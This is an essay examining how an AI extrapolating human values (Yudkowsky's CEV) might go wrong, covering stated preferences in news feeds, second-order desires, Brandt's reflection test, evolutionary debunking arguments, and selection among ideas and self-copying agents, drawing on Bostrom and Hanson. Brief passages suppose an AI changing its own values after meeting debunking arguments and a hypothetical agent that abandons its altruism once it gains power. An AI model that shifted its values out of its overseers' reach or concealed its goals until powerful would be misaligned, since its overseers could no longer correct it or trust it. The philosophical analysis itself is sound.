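If behaviour misleads, perhaps an AI should go by what people say they want, which changes the result considerably. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did.

How people are asked also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who had described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time, compared with 33% when a structured manual method replaced the interview. People still preferred the baseline, which did not come from their own description, 29% of the time after the interview and 28% of the time after the manual method.

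Milli and colleagues also tested a ranking by stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that person had judged. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common, apparently because people disliked hostility when it was aimed at them.

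This finding comes from a small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Many tweets had the same score, and when the researchers broke ties by taking hostility into account instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile to opponents without showing people more of their own side. Still, the version with random tie-breaking suggests that an AI that relies on what people say they want could also pick up their loyalty to their own group.

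### Wanting to want

Survey respondents reported what they wanted to see, but not whether they would like to be someone who wants to see it. Someone who enjoys insults aimed at the other party might say they want to see them but would rather not be someone who does.

Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who hates Steve but would disown the hatred, is about this second kind of question. Fred's stated motive, like the watch buyer's, is not his real one, and if a procedure used only the hidden motive, helping Fred would mean killing Steve. Yudkowsky's procedure reduces the hatred first and also checks whether Fred's wish to be free of it is likely to last. Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy, and the procedure predicts that his wish not to hate will grow stronger even after he learns there are no such beings.

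The procedure needs a reason to reduce Fred's hatred and keep his conscience. If it reduced the conscience instead, Fred might be glad to see Steve dead and embarrassed that he had ever hesitated. Yudkowsky has to answer that Fred wants to be rid of the hatred but not the conscience. That is a reasonable way to choose between them, but it already gives Fred's considered judgement authority over his other motives. If the unconscious part of Dai's agent could answer the same question, it would presumably choose to keep the status seeking and drop the ideals.

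In *Troubles with CEV Part1*, Caleiro gave considered judgement even more weight. He argued that an AI should preserve what people want to want as "a separate consideration", instead of hoping that it would emerge from a good enough extrapolation. Knowing more about watchmaking might correct the watch buyer's opinion of the famous brand without changing his love of admiration. If he wants not to care about admiration, Caleiro's AI would have to respect that wish even if his extrapolated self still cared.

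But a wish about one's wishes may also have a hidden motive. Perhaps the man wants to stop caring about status because people who don't care about it are admired. The same might be true of Fred's wish to be free of hatred. An AI that discarded every wish with such an origin might have few left, so on Caleiro's view what matters is whether the man stands by the wish, including after he learns where it came from.

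### A wish that never moves anyone

A commenter on Caleiro's post doubted that wanting to want something is enough. If that desire can't turn into plain wanting even in a person's most rational moments, he wrote, "I suspect it's just hot air". He added that people who seem to fall short of their goals may not really have those goals, and that they sometimes give up their stated goals when they think about them.

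He has a point about some people. Suppose the watch buyer has said for twenty years that he wishes he didn't care what others think, but has never passed up a chance to be admired, even when he was calm and had nothing to lose by doing so. An AI that reorganised his life around this wish would be acting on very little evidence. Dai's agent is a harder case. It sincerely wanted to help people and acted on that wish for years, then dropped its altruism once it had power and could have done the most good.

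The commenter's test is fairly generous, however, because it applies to a person's most rational moments, not to moments of temptation. Many second-order desires would pass it. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the thoughtful self can't stop once she is caught up in a session, but she can decide beforehand not to open the app. They observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the ones who used them most. A platform that looked only at hours of use would have put these people among its happiest users, even though their wish to be free of it was real enough to make them leave.

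The test gives an AI a way to tell some serious wishes from idle ones, by looking at what people arrange when they aren't close to temptation. It would still miss the serious wishes of people who can't make such arrangements. Someone with a severe addiction may never be calm for long enough to act, and it would be harsh to conclude that they don't really want to stop.

### The part that says "Yuck"

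Yudkowsky had a more general reply to people who feared that extrapolation would produce something horrible. He wrote that they tend to imagine a bad outcome and then say "Yuck" to it. But the extrapolation is supposed to run through the part of them that says "Yuck", not the part that imagined the outcome. Anyone who thinks humans are too rotten to trust must be comparing them with something nicer. That picture of something nicer also came from a human brain, and he proposed extrapolation as a way to extract it.

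Caleiro worries about a future devoted to eating, surviving and reproducing, which most people would find bleak if they heard about it. That reaction is as much a fact about their minds as hunger is, and a procedure that left it out would misread them. The watch buyer could likewise find a life spent collecting admiration bleak.

The argument shows that people have something better than drives, but not that an AI will look for it. An algorithm that learns from engagement can mistake someone's disgust for interest because she replied. An AI that assumes people rationally pursue their ancestral goals would treat the man's distaste for status seeking as a pose that helps him get status. The argument works only for a procedure that already gives people's judgements about outcomes authority over their impulses. Yudkowsky intended such a procedure, but this is the assumption in dispute.

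People also say "Yuck" to things they later accept. Discussing whether the past should be able to veto the future, Yudkowsky supposed that even most of the Americans who wanted to abolish slavery in 1800 would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people. An AI that treated their disgust as final would have preserved a prejudice. He therefore wanted the judgement to come from people who knew more and had thought for longer. Their disgust may differ from ours, and they might no longer mind a life that we would find bleak.

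## Whether reflection keeps or discards evolved desires

Whether people who knew more would still reject a life devoted to basic drives depends partly on how learning changes their desires. If learning gradually removes the desires people took from their culture and leaves the ones they were born with, an AI could reach Caleiro's result by letting a single person reflect for long enough, without comparing that person with anyone else.

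### Putting facts in front of a desire

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure for testing desires that he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, although it doesn't need a therapist. A person repeatedly calls to mind the facts that bear on a desire, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Brandt counts the desire as irrational if it would not survive this. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt adapted the procedure from treatments that change behaviour partly by confronting patients with facts, and left out their other methods. Nobody may praise, blame, reward or punish the person, impress them with a reputation, or help them relax, because any of these could bring in someone else's values.

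Brandt focused on things people want for their own sake. If Fred wants box A only because he thinks the diamond is in it, learning that it isn't would end that desire. A desire for the diamond itself could change only if he learned something about diamonds or about why he likes them.

Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton proposed similar tests, but Murphy (1999) points out that theirs require perfect or full information, while Brandt's requires only established facts. Railton's test also differs in asking what the informed person would want themselves to want in their present situation. CEV is closer to Railton's version, since it sets no obvious limit on what people would learn and lets Fred decide which of his desires should count.

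### What fades and what stays

Brandt expected several kinds of desire to fail his test. People pick up "artificial" desires from those around them without having experienced the thing itself. For example, someone may look down on a low-prestige job that they would enjoy. Other desires generalise from an unusual case, like a fear of all dogs after a single bite. He also expected a craving for wealth to fail if it came from a very poor childhood.

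Many cultural desires could count as artificial. The watch buyer's regard for a famous brand probably does, and an AI might conclude that the believer's wish for religious law does too. Nobody had to teach either man to feel hungry, so the test seems to put cultural desires at risk but not biological ones.

Piper's *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, illustrates how the fading would work. A baby who drinks condensed milk while being comforted may come to link the two, and as an adult may crave condensed milk to the exclusion of friendship. If she keeps reminding herself that milk and comfort are different, the craving should weaken, but her innate wish for comfort would remain. She would have shed one layer of Caleiro's onion, and in this case she would be better off.

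Brandt saw that the test could count too many desires as irrational. Nearly any learned desire might *conceivably* weaken if a person dwelt on the difference between its object and whatever first gave them pleasure. If that were enough to make a desire irrational, he wrote, then so would be a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother, and even the desire for one's own happiness. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection *would* actually weaken it. If a woman reminds herself a hundred times that carols are not the same as the warmth of her childhood home and still loves them as much, her love of carols is not irrational by this test.

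Piper thinks this distinction is empty, because "could weaken" and "would weaken" both describe imagined cases. Her objection seems too strong. We can imagine a steel cup shattering when it falls on a kitchen floor, but it wouldn't. She is right, though, that nobody can list which desires would survive without watching what happens, and Brandt needed to know some of them in advance because he wanted to defend benevolence as rational. CEV would rely on the AI's predictions instead. These would be hard to check, since no real person would have done all the reflecting.

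The desires that survive would not all be inborn. Brandt admitted that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing can extinguish them, and under his definition these are rational too. A faith learned in early childhood might therefore last as well as hunger does. The test separates desires by how hard they are to extinguish, whether they come from biology or culture, so it might remove a taste for a brand but leave a sense of humour and loyalty to a home town.

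How much of a desire survives may also depend on how long the reflection lasts. Suppose three desires each start with a strength of 10, and each reminder of the facts weakens the taste for a brand by 30%, a childhood faith by 1% and hunger not at all. After ten reminders, the taste for the brand is down to about 0.3, but the faith is still at about 9. After two hundred, the faith has fallen to 1.3 and hunger is still at 10. These rates are invented, and a real desire might stop fading at some point. But an extrapolation that runs for the equivalent of thousands of years could greatly weaken a desire that would barely fade in a human lifetime.

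Reflection can also add desires. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive awareness of the facts or if that awareness would produce it. Someone who learns how octopuses solve problems might start to care about what happens to them. If reflection adds desires like this while removing others, a person's extrapolated values would not have to reduce to biological drives.

Sennett objects that the wrong desires can pass the test. His example is an alcoholic who has lost his job, his family and his friends. The man knows all this and still can't stop wanting to drink, so by Brandt's definition his desire is rational. Sennett suggests that we could sort desires into three groups instead of two:

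- irrational desires, which the facts would change
- rational desires, which the facts would create or strengthen
- non-rational desires, which the facts would not affect

Hunger, the alcoholic's craving and a stubborn childhood faith would all be non-rational. This seems better than calling them rational, because a desire can survive reflection without the person approving of it. An AI that mistook survival for approval would give most weight to the parts of a person that evidence can't influence, many of which are probably ancestral drives. Railton's question would do better here, because the alcoholic may well want not to want a drink.

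### How the facts arrive

As Velleman (1988) notes, Brandt requires the person to consider all the available relevant information. But the form in which information is presented may affect the desire. A couple deciding whether to have a baby could read a table of how much sleep new parents lose, or watch a film of a newborn falling asleep on its father. Both would be accurate. Requiring the most vivid version may favour ancestral drives, because it is easier to film a baby than the satisfaction of finishing a doctorate.

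The order in which a person learns facts may also matter. Suppose the woman on the pill values a career and a child equally, at 5 each, and then reads two memoirs, one by a mother and one by a scientist. Each memoir adds 3 to its own side, but only 1 if the other side is already ahead, because she then reads it more critically. If she starts with the mother's, she ends with 8 for a child and 6 for a career. If she starts with the scientist's, she ends with 8 for a career and 6 for a child. An AI working out what she would want after reading both memoirs would therefore get a different answer depending on which one it assumed she read first.

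One objection to CEV extends this to arguments in general, and holds that people could be persuaded of almost anything if they heard the arguments in the right order. A possible reply is that a well-informed person would also know about order effects. Most people would dislike having values that depended on which book they read first, and might keep thinking until they found values that didn't. This could work for the woman with the memoirs, who might read both again. It is less convincing if each order leads to settled views that she is happy with, because she could know that the other order would have led her to different views and still not know which views are better.

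An AI could handle this by keeping only the wishes she would end up with under every possible order. In the example, she values both a child and a career at 6 or more whichever book she reads first, so both would stay. But some orders might lead her to give up her religion or her politics entirely, while none would stop her from being hungry. Requiring agreement between all her possible future selves could therefore strip away her culture, just as requiring agreement between different people can. Yudkowsky's measure of spread is safer, because the AI would treat her unpredictable views as a reason to wait.

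Full information may also include knowing what different lives feel like from the inside, which is difficult even for an AI to arrange. A woman who knows what it is like to love her own child can no longer see a childless life as she would have without that knowledge. If she first forgets what motherhood was like, she is no longer fully informed.

### Learning where a wish came from

The improved people in CEV would also learn how evolution gave them many of their desires. According to an evolutionary debunking argument, a value judgement loses support once selection explains why we make it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, introduce these arguments with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe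 it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. The argument is that selection worked like the pill, because it gave us values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

An evolutionary explanation could undermine a judgement, but it is less clear that it could undermine a desire. Suppose a father would rather pay for his daughter's piano lessons than for medicine for strangers' children, and thinks he is right to put her first. He then learns that parents who felt this way left more descendants. He will probably love her as much as before, but he may become less sure that she should come first. Hunger is even harder to undermine, because it doesn't involve any belief that could be mistaken.

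A very broad debunking argument might therefore make Caleiro's outcome more likely. If people lost confidence in all their judgements about fairness, honesty and beauty, they would still want food, sex and safety. An AI that ignored every debunked judgement and kept every desire that needed no justification would be left mostly with ancestral drives. This depends on which judgements the argument undermines, and philosophers disagree about that.

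### Debunking only some values

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) think the argument undermines self-interested values but not universal benevolence, as Dale and Saad report. The reasoning is that selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but it is harder to see how it could have produced equal concern for a stranger on another continent who could never reciprocate. That concern seems more like something people reached by reasoning, so the argument doesn't undermine it.

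If this is right, reflection would do nearly the opposite of what Caleiro feared. The father would still love his daughter, but he would stop thinking her interests count for more. An AI that followed his revised view would buy the medicine. It might still support some piano lessons, since children generally do better with parents who are devoted to them.

Impartiality only determines whose good matters, though, and an AI also needs to know what is good for people. An AI that thought people needed only food, safety and babies could still distribute them perfectly fairly. To avoid this, people's judgements about what makes a life go well would also have to survive reflection, and other philosophers have discussed debunking arguments against those judgements.

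Singer's opponents can also argue that impartial concern is a by-product of sympathy that evolved in small groups. Universal concern appeared late, which is some evidence against a direct evolutionary origin, but this doesn't show that reasoning alone produced it, since people may also have been meeting more strangers.

Dale and Saad also raise a practical risk. If an AI is trained to accept arguments against favouring one's own species because this bias comes from tribalism, it might also discard other values with tribal origins, such as the importance of friends and family. The father would then lose values like these along with his mistaken view about piano lessons.

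### No value untouched by selection

Sharon Street (2006) started from the broader claim that selection has greatly shaped our values. Knowing where the lions were probably helped our ancestors. But as Dale and Saad summarise her argument, there is no reason to think that knowing truths about value would have helped them reproduce. Someone who wanted to look after her children would have done so whether or not it was truly good. If there were truths about value that did not depend on us, our values would match them only by an unlikely coincidence.

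Street responded by giving up the idea of such independent truths. She defended *constructivism*, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual attitudes. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Our attitudes determine the rules of etiquette, and different attitudes would have produced different rules, so nobody worries that our ancestors' table manners failed to track the real ones.

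On this view, impartial concern has no special protection. An argument for treating all children equally may convince the father, but he judges it with a mind that selection also shaped. He can test his preference for his daughter against his sense of fairness, or against how he would feel if a stranger's child died, but not against a standard that evolution never influenced.

Street's view is more compatible with ordinary human values than it first appears, because it implies that an evolved origin alone can't be a reason to discard a value. Love of music, for example, needs no support from outside human attitudes. CEV starts from people's attitudes in much the same way.

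But constructivism doesn't guarantee what people will end up valuing. If the improved people honestly settled on food, safety and children, no independent fact would show that they were mistaken. We could object only on the basis of our own attitudes, which they might have outgrown.

People can also decide that the origins of their values matter to them. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. A fully informed version of the procedure would drop this belief because of certain facts about evolution. Evidence for those facts is then evidence against the belief, even though morality still depends on people's attitudes. The father might likewise hate to find that a preference was only a way of spreading his genes, and the procedure would have to take that reaction into account.

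### What debunking does to an alignment plan

Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments pose a problem for plans to align an AI with human values, even if nobody knows whether those arguments are sound. They do not try to settle which ones succeed.

On the most ambitious version of the argument, evolution has left our values deeply mistaken and given us no way to correct them. An engineer who believed this could not choose values for an AI. She couldn't tell it to follow the true moral theory either, because choosing that rule is itself a value judgement. On more modest versions, people can correct their values, which may be only slightly off. Dale and Saad think the global versions are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

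A debunking argument might also reduce someone's confidence in a value without removing it, and the AI would need a rule for acting on the confidence that remains. Suppose that if parents should favour their own children, the lessons are worth 10 and the medicine 4. If parents should be impartial, the lessons are worth 2 and the medicine 14. At first the father is 90% confident in the first view, so the expected value of the lessons is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 and that of the medicine is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5. After he learns about evolution, his confidence falls to 60%, and the expected values become 6.8 for the lessons and 8 for the medicine.

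Maximising expected value would favour switching to the medicine. My Favorite Theory, another rule that Dale and Saad discuss, would favour staying with the lessons because he still thinks the first view is likelier. An AI could therefore reach different results from the same loss of confidence, depending on which rule it uses. Maximising expected value requires a common scale for the two views, which may not exist, while My Favorite Theory ignores how much is at stake.

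Debunking can also change what counts as following human preferences. People may want an AI to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about where their values came from. The AI might then give less weight to preferences that rest entirely on hostility to outsiders. Debunking might even cast doubt on the rules for combining people's wishes, if those rules rest on a kind of fairness that people value only because it once helped groups to survive.

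Finally, an AI that never meets these arguments in training may come across them later by itself, and its values could then change. Hiding the arguments would be difficult because their premises are scattered through a great deal of writing. An AI that noticed they were missing might also conclude that someone had hidden them because they gave it good reason to change. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since anyone could then change its values by inventing a new one.

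Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, while remaining open to correction. They suggest making action depend on broad agreement among AIs with different outlooks. They urge caution because accepting a wrong argument could make a safe AI dangerous, whereas accepting the right one would not make a dangerous AI safe. This reasoning counts against an extrapolation that removes people's values as soon as it can explain them. But such caution would also protect prejudices, at least until someone corrected the AI.

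### Taking evolution as the guide

By contrast, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post online by December 2025, argues that an AI learning human values needs a scientific definition of them, and that evolutionary psychology can provide one. Its author, whom a commenter calls Roger, defines human values as the evolved adaptations that lead people, as social animals, to prefer some outcomes to others. On this view, the fact that a value evolved is a reason to include it.

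The AI would aim to satisfy these preferences rather than maximize inclusive fitness. Roger's examples include flowers, seashores, comfortable temperatures, attractive people, truth, beauty, honesty and a limited kind of freedom. He divides the preferences into what individuals want for themselves, such as all the money in every bank vault, and the compromises that let people live together, such as leaving other people's money alone. The AI should serve everyone equally, because people evolved a sense of fairness towards members of their society, which is now global. These preferences are much richer than "Eat Survive Reproduce", so an AI that returned them would not have defeated us in Caleiro's sense.

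Roger thinks evolved preferences give only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose people agree that a free society and a close-knit one are both better than extinction, but disagree about which of the two is better. Scoring the free society, the close-knit one and extinction at 9, 5 and 0 would fit this ordering, and so would 5, 9 and 0, but scoring extinction highest would not. Different cultures could therefore live in different ways without contradicting the shared values.

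A commenter objected that human values conflict, and that politics divides people roughly in half. Roger replied that his definition covers only what the great majority share through their genes and does not settle the rest. This brings back the problem with coherence, because the believer's religion and the artist's paintings would be permitted but would not be part of the target. An AI that promoted only the target would promote flowers and warm weather, but no particular faith or kind of art.

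The commenter further objected that evolution also gave us ambition, dominance and loyalty to our own tribe, while universal concern is a late and strange development. Roger answered that tribalism made sense on the savannah, but that in a world with nuclear weapons we should treat the whole species as our tribe. That is sensible advice, but it relies on reasoning about our situation to correct an evolved preference. He also left open what to do if 2–4% of people turned out to have inherited different values.

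Roger's theory is also supposed to show when our values are mistaken. For example, a love of sugar and fat that suited Stone Age foragers now leads to diabetes. He expects the AI to consider whether to respect such a preference, act on the one we would have if we were perfectly evolved for present conditions, find a compromise, or invent a better drug. His answer takes Yudkowsky's list of conditions and adds that we be "more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

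A reader remarked that Roger's approach continues CEV instead of replacing it. Roger largely agreed and accepted that calling it an alternative was an oversimplification. He sees reflection as one more human adaptation, which matters most when our other adaptations fail. He also concedes that evolutionary psychology is far from a detailed account of human values and that much of it is plausible stories that are hard to test.

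People may keep a value even after being told it is maladaptive. The post argues that extending moral concern to machines people have built is an evolutionary mistake, because that concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. One commenter answered that the suffering of any sentient being mattered to him, "full stop", and that he would not want to turn this feeling off even if it were an error in evolutionary terms. This is only one person's reaction, but it shows that someone can accept an evolutionary explanation of a value, at least for the sake of argument, and still hold the value.

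### Many checks and no total score

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that human values come from selection but describes them using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, which removes the mistake without killing the animal. Later selectors prevent mistakes further in advance. Pain makes us pull back from a thorn, and imagination lets us avoid the bush altogether. Human selectors also include beliefs, social norms and conscious reasoning.

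According to Heylighen, evolution never combined these selectors into a single utility function, a formula that gives every outcome one score. They work at different scales and sometimes conflict, and conscious thought is partly a process of weighing them against one another. This picture fits a woman deciding whether to have a child better than the onion does. Her fondness for babies, her interest in her work and her sense of what she owes her partner all affect the choice, and none of them is a core beneath the others.

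It also suggests that Caleiro's AI would misread the drives themselves. Heylighen draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that pursuing a goal means keeping many variables within acceptable limits. Suppose a person needs food, safety and company each to stay between 4 and 8. A life with 6 of each meets all three needs. A life with 30 of food and 2 each of safety and company meets none of them, even though its total is higher (34 instead of 18). An AI that kept adding food would go past the point where people normally stop wanting it.

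Heylighen goes further and argues that a complete utility function for the real world is impossible, because there are too many possible sequences of events to evaluate. Even chess allows about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>. This argument is weaker, because a utility function doesn't require evaluating every outcome in advance. A chess program can score the current position without listing every possible game. The claim that people don't in fact act on a utility function seems more secure, and it is enough to count against extrapolating their values by looking for one quantity behind all their wishes.

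Roger's view is close to this, but he is more open to utility functions. He accepts that people do not have one but allows an AI to use any that fits their partial ordering. Heylighen would expect any such formula to leave out important values, particularly since most values are implicit and people can't list them. If he is right that most are implicit, Brandt's procedure also has a problem, because people can't confront a value with the facts if they don't know they have it.

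### Where the four answers part

The disagreements come down to whether an evolved origin counts against a value, and what else could show that the value is mistaken.

| | Does an evolved origin count against a value? | What could show that a value is mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| De Lazari-Radek and Singer | Yes, if it favours oneself | Impartial reasoning |
| Street | Only as a guide to truths independent of us | Our other values, after reflection |
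| Dale and Saad | Perhaps, depending on the argument | They leave this open |
| *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* | No, it makes it a human value | A poor fit with present conditions, and reflection |

Contraception is a case where the last answer gives a different result from the others. A liking for sugar is an easy case for Roger, because it damages people's health and most would like to lose it. But a couple who enjoy sex, use the pill and stop at one child are also badly adapted to present conditions. Now that contraception is common, selection would favour people who wanted more children for their own sake. If "more evolved" means better adapted to a world with the pill, the couple's more evolved selves might want five children.

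Roger could reply that the AI should discuss the matter with the couple first, and that their ability to reject an instinct is itself an adaptation. They would presumably say they wanted only one child. But then their judgement determines what counts as an error, and the poor fit is only a reason to ask. Street would accept that, since she has no other standard. Singer would ask whether their choice was fair to everyone affected, including people they will never meet. If the AI relied on the fit instead, it would give the couple a stronger wish for children than they have or want to have, to correct a mistake that can be identified only through evolutionary theory.

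## How selection can take over during or after extrapolation

An AI that never treated evolution as a guide could still leave the outcome to selection. Selection happens whenever things make copies of themselves and differ in ways that affect how fast they spread. Genes, ideas, companies and computer programs all meet these conditions, and Caleiro's wide sense of Defeated by Evolution covers them all. Selection could take over during the extrapolation, when ideas compete for followers among the people in the AI's model, or afterwards, when real agents compete for resources.

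### Ideas competing inside the model

Under CEV, the AI works out what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so it has to model them arguing with, admiring and imitating one another. In that model, people can adopt an idea because it is true, because it is kind, or because holding it makes them look good.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai argues that most people play status games rather than care about using careful philosophical reasoning to work out what they ought to value. Such a game can move a value far from where it began. Suppose people admire anyone who gives their parents more than the average share of income. Everyone starts at 5%, and each year everyone tries to beat the previous year's average by one percentage point. After thirty years they give 35%, although nobody thought at the start that 35% was right. Something similar may have happened with filial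 piety in imperial China, where people honored sons and daughters who cut flesh from their own bodies to make medicinal broth for a sick parent.

This is a problem for CEV because the competition also produces agreement. By the end, everyone in the model might sincerely believe that decent children give 35%. An AI looking for a strong, clear and nearly unanimous wish would find one. If some of the children secretly resent the payments, an AI that could read their private opinions would do better than a public vote. But if they have all come to believe in the payments, the AI would find no hidden disagreement.

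Status may explain less of morality than Dai thinks. In *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality*, DeScioli and Kurzban (2013) consider how bystanders choose sides when two people quarrel. Fights do less harm if the bystanders all take the same side. They could all side with whoever has higher status, but that would help high-status people exploit others. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that moral condemnation guides bystanders to the same side instead. If so, morality partly protects people from those with high status. But the best moral ideas won't necessarily spread, because a rule for choosing sides works as long as everyone expects everyone else to use it. A rule against hitting first could work, and so could a rule against working on the wrong day.

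Improving people might intensify the competition. *Morally Full Of Ourselves* argues that people today moralise more than their ancestors did, and more often want to be prophets and activists, because they feel higher in status. Part of its evidence is that several language models rated the thesis plausible, which is weak support. But if the thesis is right, the better-informed and more capable people in CEV might all feel important, and more of them would try to reform everyone else.

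Yudkowsky replies that CEV may judge some of the ways ideas spread "not worth extrapolating". If people could exclude trash television on these grounds, they could also exclude the contest over who gives their parents most. They can do this if the AI asks them first, as Yudkowsky intended, but after thirty years they would call the contest moral progress.

Even then, people would probably not want to exclude admiration altogether. Suppose a student comes to share her teacher's concern for animals. His arguments persuade her, but she listens to them because she wants to be like him. If an AI excluded her admiration when extrapolating her values, it might also exclude the effect of his arguments.

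### Agents that outgrow the rest

*Troubles with CEV Part2* discusses competition after the extrapolation in reply to people who fear that an AI acting for all humanity would be totalitarian. Caleiro expected such an AI to become the most powerful agent on Earth and thought this was an advantage, because a single dominant power could stop selection from being the main force in history. Selection works on genes, ideas, individuals, institutions and groups at the same time, and the fastest level can determine the outcome before the others have changed much.

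Caleiro also thought that selection tends to lower incomes as populations grow, and that today's abundance is an exception. On his account, much of what we value, such as dancing, singing and getting jokes, evolved as signalling, which uses up resources to show off one's qualities. If the benefits of these signals no longer justified the resources they used, competitors who dropped them would get ahead.

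A small advantage is enough. Suppose one type of agent grows 2% faster per generation than another. If the faster type makes up a share *p* of the population, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

odds after *t* generations = starting odds × 1.02<sup>*t*</sup>.

A type that starts at 1% has odds of 1/99. At 99% its odds are 99, which is 9,801 times higher. If the odds grow by 2% each generation, that increase takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.02, or about 464 generations.

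| Generation | Share of the faster type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 232 | 50% |
| 300 | 79% |
| 400 | 97% |
| 464 | 99% |

This would take about 11,600 years with human generations of 25 years, but about fifteen months with programs that copy themselves once a day.

The formula assumes that the advantage never changes, that offspring always belong to their parent's type, and that the faster type does not die out by chance while it is rare. These assumptions can fail. For example, if 3% of the faster type's children take up the slower way of life in every generation, the faster type's growth relative to the slower type's falls from 1.02 to 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.99, and its share shrinks. Selection would then favour any families within the faster type that were better at keeping their children in its way of life.

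The formula also describes shares of the population, not absolute numbers. If the slower type stays at 99 members and the faster type starts with one, there will be about 9,800 of the faster type after 464 generations and still 99 of the slower. But if there is only enough food for 100, just one of the slower type will be left. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes these two senses of "outcompeted" and thinks both would be disasters. Even where the slower type survives, its competitors take up space, sunlight and matter that it could have put to better use.

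### Work without fun

Bostrom describes two possible futures in which the winners lack what we value. The first involves *uploading*, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Uploaded minds copy themselves and start to hire parts of other minds, first for arithmetic, then for language, and then to run their lives. Minds that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose ground. Bostrom calls the winners the Mindless Outsourcers, and their economy might be enormously rich but contain nobody who could enjoy it.

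In the other future, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious, but the fittest way to live is constant, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Art, jokes and friendship become rare or disappear, and so do sex, parenting and the enjoyment of food. In one respect this is worse than the narrow failure, because an AI that reduced people to their ancestral drives would still leave them those last three.

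People who enjoy life have done well so far, but Bostrom thinks this may be temporary. Few people today have as many children as they could, and human reproduction is slow, so the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and would need no childhood, so their numbers might double within days. Without limits on copying, average income would fall towards subsistence.

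Singing and dancing could survive if they still signalled something useful, but Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads may not need. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. The signals that did survive might also have no value in themselves, as when the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest destroyed vast amounts of wealth at potlatch ceremonies where their chiefs competed.

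Evolution has led from microbes to beings that make music, but this doesn't show that it will keep producing good results. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings evolved, those on the remaining planets would still look back on a record of success.

Bostrom sees no strong reason to think that evolution leads to either future by default, or that it doesn't. Minds like ours might stay competitive if, for example, arithmetic, language and decision-making work well only when each fits closely with the others.

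### Changing who grows fastest

If evolution is heading that way, one remedy is to prevent the dangerous types from arising. Careful copying could eliminate random mutations, but agents also change as they learn. Bostrom adds that some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure if doing so increased their fitness.

Bostrom prefers the other remedy, changing what makes a type successful. In the growth example, a tax that reduced the faster type's offspring by 3% would be enough to make it decline. He suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. He would not get rid of all the minds that don't, since robots without feelings could make everyone richer.

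He doubts that people who value such minds would pay for them voluntarily. A million people might all want art and friendship to exist in the distant future, but each would see that their own contribution made almost no difference, and spend the money on something else. The faster types might also steal from the slower ones, or get laws passed in their favour.

A single country could not solve the problem for long either. If it taxes drudgery and its economy grows 1% a year while its neighbour's grows 3%, the ratio of the neighbour's economy to its own will increase about sevenfold in a century. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, such as a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code.

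He considers how the slower types might survive without a singleton. In a war over resources, some of them could promise permanent loyalty to the side that eventually won, in return for permanent protection. But the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, and creating it would have required a destructive war.

Bostrom's argument supports Caleiro's view that a singleton could be worth having, but not his claim that we need one soon. How soon we need one depends on how quickly the fastest agents can multiply, which Caleiro did not estimate. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. A singleton could make the narrow failure permanent too.

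### Descendants who want descendants

People can also adapt to a government that decides who may reproduce. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that selection under a democratic world government would favour people who gained influence over it, while under an autocrat it would favour those who gained his approval. These people would have more descendants, and their political skills would spread.

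More broadly, Hanson predicts that our descendants will mainly value reproduction, and will know it. Selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than their rivals. Humans behave this way only roughly, through habits and desires that suited past conditions. An agent that directly wanted descendants could work out how to get them in conditions its ancestors had never met. Hanson thinks this would give it an advantage, whether it was biological or artificial. Extrapolating the wishes of people alive today probably wouldn't produce the goal of spreading genes, but he thinks further selection would eventually produce creatures who had that goal.

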